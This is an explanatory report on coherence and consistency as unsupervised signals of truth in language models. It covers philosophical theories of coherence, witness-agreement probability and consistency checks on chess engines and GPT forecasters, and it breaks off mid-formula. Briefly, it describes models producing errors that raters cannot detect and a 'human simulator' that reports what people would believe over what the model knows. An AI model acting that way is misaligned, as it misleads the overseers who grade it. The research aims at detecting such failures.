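# Coherence and consistency as unsupervised signals of truth in language models

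## What does it mean to use coherence as a signal of truth?

Coherence methods assess or improve a language model's answers using how well those answers fit together, rather than a list of correct answers. For example, if a model gives a 60% probability to both "the treaty will pass" and "the treaty will not pass", a reader can tell it has made a mistake without knowing whether the treaty will pass. Since about 2022, researchers have used this idea to find errors in models' answers, look for information inside the models, and train models without human graders.

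Philosophers use the word *coherence* in a "bewildering variety of ways", as Worsnip writes in *Coherence*. Here it means how well a set of answers fits together, whether through logical consistency, probabilistic consistency or mutual support.

### When nobody can mark the answers

A language model starts as a *base model*, a neural network trained only to predict text. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on people's examples of good answers, or on their judgements about which of two answers is better. A *label* is a judgement attached to one item, such as "true" beside a claim.

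Training on human text and ratings carries human error into the model. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain that a model trained to imitate people may copy their misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They attribute the problem to the training objective rather than a lack of ability, so they doubt that larger models alone would fix it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) warn that the problem may get worse as models move into domains where human feedback is less reliable.

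In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. The participants' *accuracy*, the share of items on which an answer matches the known correct one, was 60% on the test posts. A model that had correct labels to learn from reached about 80%. On the 48 examples meant for teaching the model, the human labels were 53.8% accurate, so a developer who relied on them would have trained the model on labels little better than guesses. The researchers could detect these errors only because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

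Often there is no such record. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical preprints, most of them the work of an unreleased model. The company withdrew three the next day over a sign error and revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes some of the papers as incomprehensible even to experts. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects some of the other proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Long-range forecasts and legal judgements are harder to check than mathematics because they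 have no equivalent of Lean.

### Coherence as truth, and coherence as evidence

On the *coherence theory of truth*, a statement is true if and only if it coheres with some specified set of statements, usually ones that somebody believes. Its main rival is the correspondence theory, on which objective features of the world make a statement true. For example, a correspondence theorist holds that falling snow makes "snow is falling" true, while a coherence theorist holds that the statement's truth depends on its relation to other statements (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Coherence Theory of Truth*).

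The machine learning methods assume only that coherence is *evidence* of truth, much as agreement between witnesses is evidence about a crime. They do not need the stronger theory that truth consists in coherence. Philosophers also separate the two claims. Olsson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, observes that modern coherentists typically have a theory of what *justifies* a belief, and either favour a correspondence theory of truth or take the notion of truth for granted.

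A correspondence theorist can accept the weaker claim because facts do not conflict with one another. If snow is falling in Oslo at noon, it cannot also be true that no snow is falling there at that time. Any set of statements that matches the facts must therefore be consistent, so an inconsistent set must contain at least one false statement. Consistency is weaker evidence of truth, since a consistent set may still fail to match the facts. How much it should raise anyone's confidence depends on where the answers came from.

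The philosopher Brand Blanshard argued in 1939 that coherence cannot be the test of truth if truth is correspondence to objective facts, because a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match the facts. Since he held that coherence is the test, he concluded that truth cannot be correspondence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. A fever is a useful sign of infection, though it is not itself an infection and sometimes misleads. If coherence is also a good but fallible test, we should expect coherent beliefs to be false sometimes, and Blanshard's conclusion does not follow. Donald Davidson, who took truth to be correspondence, similarly argued that a statement's fit with our beliefs is a good indication that it corresponds to the facts.

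When researchers test coherence methods, they treat coherence as evidence of truth rather than as truth itself. Wen and colleagues have a model choose labels that fit together, then grade those labels against a benchmark's correct answers. This grading would be pointless if truth were simply the coherence of the labels. Obeying one easy rule is also weak evidence that labels are correct. In their blog-post experiment, the human labels perfectly followed the rule that A and B cannot each be more likely than the other to be the man's post, but were barely more accurate than a coin toss on the training examples.

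### The constraints

A *consistency constraint* is a rule linking answers that someone can check without knowing which answers are true. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) give the general form in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*: if questions are related in a known way, their correct answers must be related in a matching way. The checker has to know how the questions relate, for example that one is the negation of the other, but this is usually far easier than answering them.

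The table lists the main constraints, where $F(A)$ is the probability a model assigns to statement $A$. The formulas for negation, paraphrase and conjunction follow *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024), which gives ten such rules for models that predict events.

| Constraint | Rule | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | $F(A) + F(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 50% for "Trump will be elected" and 70% for "someone other than Trump will be elected" |
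| Paraphrase | $F(A) = F(B)$ when $A$ and $B$ mean the same | 30% for "it will rain in Lima tomorrow" and 50% for "Lima will have rain tomorrow" |
| Conjunction | $F(A \text{ and } B)$ is at most the smaller of $F(A)$ and $F(B)$, and at least $F(A) + F(B) - 1$ | 40% for rain and 60% for rain with wind |
| Exclusive answers | Two different answers to one question cannot both be right | Marking both "5 pencils" and "6 pencils" as the correct count for the same box |
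| Transitivity | If $A$ ranks above $B$ and $B$ above $C$, then $A$ ranks above $C$ | Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal, Cal is taller than Ann |
| Probability axioms | Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, a certainty gets 1, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up | 60% for each of two rival parties to win the same election |
| Mutual predictability | Each label is easy to infer from all the others | Marking "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 5 = 8" true but "4 + 4 = 8" false |

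Some of these rules are very easy to satisfy. A model that answers 50% to everything passes negation and paraphrase, and it stays within the bounds for conjunction. It fails on a three-way election, because its probabilities for the candidates add up to 150%. It also fails the rule for conditional probability, $F(A) \times F(B \mid A) = F(A \text{ and } B)$, where $F(B \mid A)$ is the probability of $B$ given that $A$ happens. The left side comes to 25% and the right side to 50%. Burns and colleagues use the negation rule, so they add a separate requirement for confidence to stop a pair of 50% scores from counting as a solution.

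Unlike the other kinds of coherence, mutual predictability is a matter of degree rather than a law of logic. To measure it, Wen and colleagues hide one label, show the model all the others, and record the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. They repeat this for every item and add up the log probabilities. The total is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model can recognise.

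The idea has a precedent in philosophy. In 1946 C. I. Lewis called a set of reported facts "congruent" if the others, taken together, make each one more probable. Olsson's entry illustrates this with a robbery: John was at the scene, he owns the type of gun the robber used, and he deposited a large sum the next day. None of these facts follows logically from the other two, but each is more probable given them.

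Lewis, however, asked whether the other members *raise* each member's probability, while Wen and colleagues measure how high that probability is. If every label is "true", the labels score well on mutual predictability alone, because each is very easy to predict from the others. Wen and colleagues add simple logical constraints to exclude that result.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines coherence more generally, as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, meaning how probable the model makes all of them together. The paper also proves that self-improvement through coherence succeeds when the model's starting probabilities approximate the process that generated the data well. On this account, coherence uses what the base model has already learned, so poor starting probabilities are a problem.

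### Four uses

The most modest use is **catching errors**. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team cannot win without doing so. Fluri and colleagues point out that if it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though nobody can tell in advance which. This use assumes only that facts do not conflict. Finding no inconsistency proves little, because consistent forecasts can all be wrong.

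Researchers also use constraints to **search a model's activations**. *Activations* are the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that turns those numbers into a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results, often squeezing the total into a range from 0 to 1. Researchers normally use labeled examples to set the weights. Burns and colleagues set them without labels, using contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe so that "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" receive opposite and confident scores. They were looking for *latent knowledge*, information that the model holds whether or not its output states it. The method assumes that few features of a model other than truth behave this way.

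Developers can use coherence to choose labels, picking a whole set of answers at once because they fit together. Internal coherence maximization, the algorithm of Wen and colleagues, searches for labels that are mutually predictable and logically consistent. Developers can then train the base model on these labels as if people had written them.

The remaining use is **training for consistency**, which directly rewards a model for giving consistent answers across related questions, wordings or samples. Machine learning researchers have long used similar methods, such as training a classifier to give the same output after a small change to the input. Fluri and colleagues note that developers usually did so because labels were expensive, which is a milder problem than having nobody who can supply them.

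Using coherence for more than catching errors requires stronger evidence. A method that uses coherence to fit a probe, assign labels or set a training reward picks one coherent pattern out of many, and it works only if that pattern is the true one. A wrong pattern also does more harm when it is used in training, because the model learns it.

Researchers test a method on questions whose answers they already know. They run it without access to the benchmark's correct answers, called the *golden labels*, and then compare its answers with them. Accuracy is the simplest score, but it misleads when one kind of item dominates. If 99 of 100 computer commands are harmless, a program that approves every command is 99% accurate but fails to catch the harmful one.

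Canavan and colleagues therefore also look at how well a method ranks items, using AUROC, the chance that a random true item scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three true statements score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two false ones score 0.4 and 0.1. With a cut-off at 0.5, the method gets four of the five right, an accuracy of 80%. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Both numbers measure how a method does on questions with known answers, and its performance on questions without them has to be inferred.

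### Two objections

False statements can satisfy the same coherence rules as true ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Jane Austen was hanged for murder", which fits some consistent set of statements. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features can satisfy the constraint behind contrast-consistent search. A coherent model of human belief also satisfies the coherence rules, so a method that uses them might find a *human simulator*, which gives the answers a human observer would believe even where the language model's own information implies something else.

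## Why would coherent answers be more likely to be true?

False answers can fit together, so coherence is evidence of truth only if something connects the two. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed two connections. When witnesses agree without copying one another, and each has some ability to tell true from false, their shared story is more likely to be true than if only one of them had told it. And when someone's probabilities break the rules of probability, some other set of probabilities obeys the rules and is more accurate however the facts turn out.

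### Agreeing witnesses

In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, C. I. Lewis considers "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". He held that their agreement makes the story highly probable, even if each report is weak evidence and the story is improbable in itself. A false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories, so two false witnesses would rarely tell the same one. He compared this coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large lot every time.

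A yes-no question illustrates the effect. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and that each of two witnesses is right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true. If they answer independently, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They agree only in these two cases, so when they agree, they are right with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. If a third such witness independently gives the same answer, this rises to about 0.93.

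If the second witness copies the first, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.70. If the second witness copies half the time and otherwise answers independently, the probability rises to about 0.75. Olsson (2002) argues more generally in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* that a little influence between witnesses weakens the effect of agreement without removing it.

Agreement can also count against an answer. If each witness is right only 40% of the time, both are right with probability 0.16 and both are wrong with probability 0.36. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.16/0.52, or about 0.31, which is lower than the 0.4 for one witness alone.

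As Lewis pointed out, agreement is stronger evidence when there are many possible stories. Suppose ten people are equally likely to have committed a burglary. Each of two independent witnesses names the burglar 40% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the nine innocent people at random. If one witness names John, the probability that he is the burglar is 0.40. If both name him, it rises to 0.80, because two mistaken witnesses would usually name different people. With ten suspects, these witnesses are right four times as often as random guessing would be, but the same 40% accuracy would be worse than chance on a yes-no question.

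Many of the methods in this report lose this advantage because they use yes-or-no or true-or-false questions, and when only two answers are possible, two witnesses who are both wrong always agree.

### What independence means

One witness's report can make another's more likely even when the two are independent. Olsson imagines that Peter calls Robert a professional criminal and Helen says that Robert has a gun. After hearing Peter, we should be a little more confident that Helen will mention a gun, since criminals are more likely to own one. The witnesses still count as independent if, once we know whether Robert has a gun, Peter's statement doesn't change what Helen is likely to say.

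This is *conditional independence*. Let $E_1$ and $E_2$ be the two witnesses' reports that $A$ is true. The reports are conditionally independent if

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A).$$

In the 70% example, a "yes" from one witness raises the chance of a "yes" from the other from 50% to 58%. But if we know the true answer is "yes", the chance is 70% whatever the first witness said.

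Lewis's own definition was weaker, requiring only that one report not make the other more likely when the claim is false. Olsson argues that this is too weak, and most later results use both equations.

### Can coherence create credibility?

Lewis thought that each report needs some credibility of its own before agreement can add to it. The philosopher Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985. He argued from Lewis's example of witnesses that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", as long as the witnesses are independent. BonJour wanted to justify beliefs about the world by their coherence alone, so he could not start by assuming that some of them were already credible.

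Probability theory favours Lewis. For conditionally independent reports, Bayes's theorem gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid E_1, E_2)}{P(\neg A \mid E_1, E_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_1 \mid A)}{P(E_1 \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid A)}{P(E_2 \mid \neg A)}.$$

The left side is the odds on $A$ after both reports, and the first fraction on the right is the odds beforehand. Each of the other fractions compares how likely a witness is to assert $A$ when it is true and when it is false. If a report is useless by itself, the witness is equally likely to make it either way, so its fraction is 1. The odds therefore stay the same however many such witnesses agree. Olsson proves the same result for witnesses who report different but related facts.

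BonJour's defenders have several replies. Roche suggests that by "no credibility" BonJour meant that a report leaves its claim with a 50% probability of being true. Two such reports can together be strong evidence. If John is one of ten equally likely suspects and one witness's word raises his probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, a second independent witness of the same quality raises it to 90%. But a report that takes a claim from 10% to 50% is already good evidence by itself, so on this reading the reports have the individual credibility that Lewis required.

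Michael Huemer published an early version of the argument against BonJour in 1997 and later withdrew it. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 paper of the same name, he explains that a coherentist can reject conditional independence. The second witness's agreement still supports $A$ if, once the first witness has asserted $A$, the second is more likely to concur when $A$ is true than when it is false.

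For example, suppose that if $A$ is true, the two witnesses either both assert it or both stay silent, with equal probability. If $A$ is false, exactly one of them asserts it, and each is equally likely to do so. Each witness then asserts $A$ half the time whether or not it is true, so a single assertion is no evidence for $A$. Two assertions prove that $A$ is true, but so do two silences, and Huemer assumes that no coherentist would want that second result.

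Huemer avoids it by redefining a report without credibility as one that has no effect when the other witness fails to back it up. This concedes more to Lewis than it may seem to, because if an unsupported report leaves the probability of $A$ unchanged and a supported one raises it, then hearing the first report must raise it somewhat before we know what the second witness will say. In *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book of that name, Huemer (2006) also admits that his alternative to conditional independence is no easier to justify than the assumptions it replaces.

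Reports that are worthless individually can still be evidence when they agree on details. Suppose a witness says "Robert did it" half the time, whether or not Robert is guilty. If he is guilty, the witness describes the coat he wore, and if he is not, the witness invents one of 100 equally likely coats. One such report is no evidence of Robert's guilt. But if two witnesses both accuse him and describe the same coat, even odds on his guilt become 100 to 1. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2014) shows that the results against BonJour do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. The agreement is evidence because two people are unlikely to invent the same detail separately, so it stops being evidence if they share a habit of inventing that detail.

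Even if each report has some credibility, we cannot infer from coherence alone how probable the shared story is. When two independent witnesses agree perfectly, the probability that they are right is 0.52 if each is right 51% of the time, and 0.99 if each is right 90% of the time. The answer therefore depends heavily on the initial degree of credibility, contrary to Lewis's claim that we need to know only that there is some.

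### The impossibility results

Using coherence to choose between rival sets of answers works only if the more coherent set is more likely to be true, which is a stronger condition than agreement being able to help. Philosophers call a measure of coherence *truth-conducive* if a higher score always means a higher probability that the whole set is true, other things being equal.

Plausible measures fail this test. One divides the probability that all the statements are true by the probability that at least one is, so statements that mean the same thing score 1. In Olsson's example, two people report that a die landed on one, and their reports score 1. If 99 people report a one and a hundredth person reports "one or two", the score falls to 0.5, even though these reports are much better evidence that the die landed on one.

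Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that the problem affects every measure of a certain kind. They show that four principles cannot all hold:

- Separability: the more coherent a set of reports is, the more confident we should be that it is true, other things being equal.
- Holism: coherence applies to sets of any size.
- Ordering: for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these rankings are transitive.
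- Probabilism: coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims and their combinations.

They assume that the witnesses are conditionally independent, equally reliable, and better than useless without being perfect. For three claims, let $a_i$ be the prior probability that exactly $i$ of them are false. Let $x$ be the probability that a witness reports a false claim divided by the probability that the witness reports a true one, so a smaller $x$ means a better witness. Then

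$$P(\text{all three true} \mid \text{all three reported}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3}.$$

The proof compares two sets of claims, which we can call the red set and the blue set.

| | Red set | Blue set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that all three are true | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Prior probability that exactly one is false | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prior probability that exactly two are false | 0.10 | 0.70 |
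| Prior probability that all three are false | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Probability that all are true after strong reports ($x = 0.1$) | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Probability that all are true after weaker reports ($x = 0.5$) | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Reliable witnesses rarely make two mistakes between them, so the main risk is that one claim is false, which is more likely in the red set. Less reliable witnesses might easily make two mistakes, which is the main risk in the blue set. Which set is more likely to be true therefore depends on how reliable the witnesses are. A measure that satisfies Probabilism depends only on the claims, so its ranking cannot change with the witnesses' reliability. Whichever set it ranks higher will be less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

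Olsson's 2005 theorem supports a similar conclusion with a simpler case, in which two witnesses both report $A$. He varies the prior probability of $A$ and lets the reports change our estimate of the witnesses' reliability. If a measure gives different coherence scores for two prior probabilities of $A$, some initial probability that the witnesses are reliable makes the more coherent case less likely to be true. Olsson assumes that the witnesses are independent and individually credible, that coherence depends only on the probabilities of what they report, and that "other things being equal" means holding fixed only the factors that can vary independently of coherence.

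Critics have attacked most of these assumptions. Bovens and Hartmann themselves think Ordering is the weakest of their four principles. Symptoms that all point to one disease clearly cohere better than symptoms that rarely occur together, but for more complicated sets there may be no answer to which is more coherent. Accepting that some sets can't be ranked avoids the contradiction, but it does little to help an algorithm that has to score every set of labels.

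Huemer rejects the idea that coherence depends only on what the witnesses report. If a second, independent witness also asserts $A$, we have more reason to believe it, but not if the first witness just repeats $A$, even though the content of the reports is the same in both cases. He concludes that either the source of a report affects coherence, or coherence does not always add justification. Either way, we need to know whether a set of answers came from independent sources, as well as how well the answers fit together.

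He also argues for holding fixed the prior probability of each individual claim. Tomoji Shogenji's measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their individual probabilities:

$$C(A_1, \ldots, A_n) = \frac{P(A_1 \wedge \cdots \wedge A_n)}{P(A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_n)}.$$

If the individual probabilities stay fixed, a more coherent set is more likely to be true on this measure. But the denominator is then constant, so the score is just the joint probability multiplied by a constant. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that adding conditions like this risks making coherence truth-conducive by definition.

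Other philosophers accept the theorems and defend a looser connection. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, on almost all the well-known measures, higher coherence usually comes with higher probability. In *Why Coherence Matters* (2023), Hartmann and Trpin propose a new measure and find that it tracks the truth better than its rivals. They argue that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we lack more direct evidence.

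A labelling algorithm can be useful without being right every time, so this looser connection may be enough. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, so researchers have to measure experimentally how often the most coherent set of answers is true. Neither theorem affects the use of inconsistencies to catch errors.

### Coherence and accuracy

The argument from accuracy concerns probabilities that obey the rules of probability, even if the claims don't support one another. It grew out of an older argument about betting. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a person's probability for a claim as the price at which they would buy or sell a bet on it.

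Suppose a forecaster gives 0.6 to $A$ and 0.6 to not-$A$. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if $A$ is true, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if $A$ is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she spends 120 cents, gets back 100, and loses 20 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. A forecaster is open to a Dutch book if and only if her probabilities break the rules of probability. The size of the guaranteed loss can also measure how inconsistent her probabilities are.

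An obvious objection is that the forecaster could refuse to bet. Losing money is also a practical problem, and it is not clear what it has to do with truth. De Finetti had another result that avoids betting altogether. He scored forecasts by their squared error, now usually called the *Brier score*, where lower is better. If $A$ is true, the forecaster's total error on the two claims is

$$(0.6 - 1)^2 + (0.6 - 0)^2 = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.$$

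If $A$ is false, the two terms swap places and the total is still 0.52. If she had given 0.5 to each claim, her total would have been 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. She could have known that this would score better without knowing anything about $A$.

The same correction works for any probabilities $p$ and $q$ given to a claim and its negation. Subtracting half of the excess, $(p + q - 1)/2$, from each makes them add up to 1 and lowers the total error by $(p + q - 1)^2/2$, whichever claim is true. For example, the earlier forecasts of 50% for "Trump will be elected" and 70% for "someone other than Trump will be elected" become 40% and 60%, which lowers the total error by 0.02 whoever wins.

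In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce argued that accuracy alone gives us a reason to have coherent probabilities, and he extended the result beyond squared error. *Probabilistic Coherence and Proper Scoring Rules* (Predd et al., 2009) then proved it for every continuous *proper* scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect their best score when they report the probabilities they hold. Under any such rule, for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome, and no coherent forecast can be beaten this way.

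The choice of scoring rule matters. If we add up the plain distances from the truth without squaring them, answers of 0.6 and 0.6 total 1.0, and so do answers of 0.5 and 0.5. But plain distance is not a proper rule, because someone who thinks a claim is 70% likely would expect to score best by reporting 100%.

The theorem also guarantees only that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower error whether $A$ is true or false. That forecast is usually close to the incoherent one, and other coherent forecasts can do much worse. For example, a forecast of 0.1 for $A$ and 0.9 for not-$A$ is coherent, but if $A$ is true its total error is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, about three times that of the incoherent 0.6 and 0.6. Only coherent forecasts that give $A$ between about 0.49 and 0.51 beat 0.6 and 0.6 in both outcomes. A model that becomes coherent by moving outside this range could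 increase its error, and it needs information about $A$ to know which way to move.

### Are many answers from one model independent witnesses?

The accuracy argument needs no assumptions about where the probabilities came from, but it guarantees only a small improvement. Agreement between witnesses can raise the probability of an answer from 70% to near certainty, but nearly all of that gain depends on the witnesses being independent and reliable to begin with. Researchers who treat a model's agreement with itself as strong evidence are therefore relying on both conditions.

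Independence is doubtful when all the replies come from one model. Suppose someone asks a model the same question ten times and samples each reply at random. For a given model and wording, the ten replies are independent in the same way as ten rolls of a loaded die. But conditional independence also requires that, once we know the true answer, seeing one reply doesn't help us predict the others. If a model has learned a popular misconception, a wrong first reply is good evidence that the next nine will be wrong too.

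Suppose a model always answers 60% of yes-no questions correctly, always gets another 20% wrong, and guesses at random on the rest each time it is asked. Its accuracy is 70%, the same as that of the witnesses above. If ten independent witnesses all agreed, they would be right with probability above 0.999. When ten answers from this model agree, they are right with probability 0.75, and asking it a thousand more times would not help, because repetition filters out random errors but not systematic ones. Bovens and Hartmann make the same point about human sources, noting that if they act in unison, we might as well have heard from only one.

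Asking different but related questions may help, because a misconception about one may not extend to the others. This works less well if the model can see its earlier answers. In his review, Huemer reports Olsson's observation that someone who remembers one thing is more likely to "remember" others that fit with it. A model that answers a series of questions in one conversation can likewise fit its later answers to its earlier ones. Using separate conversations prevents this, but the answers still come from a model with the same training. Answers from different models are more independent, though models trained on much of the same text may share its mistakes.

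Initial reliability has to hold on the questions at hand. The imaginary model is well above chance on average, but it is always wrong on some questions, and it agrees with itself just as strongly on those. We also can't discover reliability by measuring agreement. Two independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of yes-no questions, and so do two who are each right only 30% of the time. To tell the two pairs apart, we need other evidence, such as a few questions whose answers we already know.

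## What can consistency checks show about a model no human can grade?

Agreement between witnesses is good evidence only if they are reliable and reasonably independent. But if two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong even if those conditions don't hold, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

Fluri and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. The tester picks a relation $P$ between questions and a relation $Q$ that must then hold between their correct answers. For example, if one question is the negation of another ($P$), the correct probabilities must add up to 1 ($Q$). Writing $f(x)$ for the model's answer to question $x$, the tester looks for cases that break the rule

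$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots).$$

If a consistency rule has no exceptions, a single violation proves that the model made an error. Fluri and colleagues mostly use such rules, so they miss answers that are implausible together but not contradictory. Software engineers call this kind of checking *metamorphic testing* and use it when they don't know what a program should output but do know how its outputs should be related.

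### Chess engines stronger than any human

Chess engines already play far better than people. We can see whether an engine wins, but we usually can't tell whether its evaluation of a particular position is right. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. They used four rules:

- **Board transformations:** in a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to who should win.
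- **Position mirroring:** if White and Black swap setups, the player with a given setup should have the same chances as before.
- **Forced moves:** if a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves:** playing the move that Leela itself considers best should leave the evaluation about the same.

They generated 200,000 random pawnless positions to test the board transformations and took 400,000 positions from master-level games to test each of the other rules. The table gives the share of positions where two evaluations that should match differ by more than a given amount.

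| Rule | Gap above 0.05 | Gap above 0.25 | Gap above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

If the chance of a draw stays the same, a gap of 0.5 means Leela's estimate of the chance of winning changed by 25 percentage points. Such gaps were rare, but a novice could recognise them as mistakes. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

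Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The failure rate also depended on how the testers chose positions. When Leela searched 1,600 positions per evaluation, random sampling found gaps above 0.5 in 0.05% of cases. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined the positions with the largest gaps, found them in 0.2% to 0.5%.

Engines that play about equally well can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, after adjusting each to play about as well as Leela. The version with a neural network had gaps above 0.25 on 5.1% of recommended moves, compared with 1.6% for the version with hand-written evaluation rules. The second version searched about 50 times as many positions to reach the same strength, and another experiment suggested that this extra search made it more consistent.

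### Forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues then tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on events that had not yet happened. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Rule | Test | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 pairs of opposite questions | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 questions, each with three rewordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
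| Monotonicity | 50 quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as the 100-metre world record, forecast for five different years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes's rule, $P(A \mid B)P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 51 sets of four questions | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did better on every rule, but only slightly better on Bayes's rule. The rates of strong violations can't be compared across rules because the rules are scored differently. A strong violation of negation requires the two probabilities to add up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. The score for Bayes's rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of just over 0.04 is enough.

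The researchers also told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the paraphrase rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Results on the Bayes's rule check did not improve either. Getting a model to pass one check may therefore not help it pass the others.

The test of legal judgments used a smaller language model that predicts whether a case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Rewording a random fact changed the prediction only when the model's predicted probability was already close to 50%. Rewording the fact that the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions.

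They also gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail, then altered the records, for example by adding earlier crimes. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse version. This failure rate is much lower than for forecasts, probably because each record contained only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule to them. But passing this test doesn't show that the rule is a good one, since a program that refused bail to everyone would never fail.

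### Measuring a contradiction by a trader's profit

Fluri and colleagues used a different scoring formula for almost every rule, so the results are hard to combine. Paleka and colleagues instead measure every violation by the profit a trader could make from it regardless of the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to "Trump will be elected" and 0.7 to "someone other than Trump will be elected", and treats these as prices for tickets that each pay $1 if their claim is true. A trader can sell the forecaster one of each for $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book, and the guaranteed profit is called *arbitrage*.

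If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever, and every inconsistency would be worth an infinite amount. Paleka and colleagues therefore assume that prices move as the trader buys and sells. In their version, moving the price of a claim from $p_0$ to $p_1$ earns the trader $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ if the claim is true and $\ln((1-p_1)/(1-p_0))$ if it is false. The *arbitrage metric* is the largest profit the trader can guarantee. For a claim $A$ and its negation, it is

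$$V = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{F(A)(1 - F(\neg A))} + \sqrt{(1 - F(A))F(\neg A)}\right).$$

If the prices are 0.5 and 0.7, the trader does best by moving them to about 0.40 and 0.60, which earns her 0.043 whoever wins. In effect, she sells about 0.42 of each ticket while their combined price falls from $1.20 to $1. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, which is roughly what a trader can make from prices of 0.5 and 0.6.

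This metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 for a claim and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9, while 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1. Both pairs are off by 0.1, but the first allows a profit of 0.057, more than five times as much as the second. The first pair is also much further apart in odds, since 0.89 means odds of about 8 to 1 in favour of the claim, while 0.01 for its negation implies 99 to 1.

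Their *frequentist metric* asks whether an inconsistency is too large to be noise. Imagine a forecaster who answers each question by running 400 fresh simulations of the future and reporting how often the event occurs. Since a claim and its negation get separate simulations, her probabilities will be slightly inconsistent by chance. For negation, the metric is approximately

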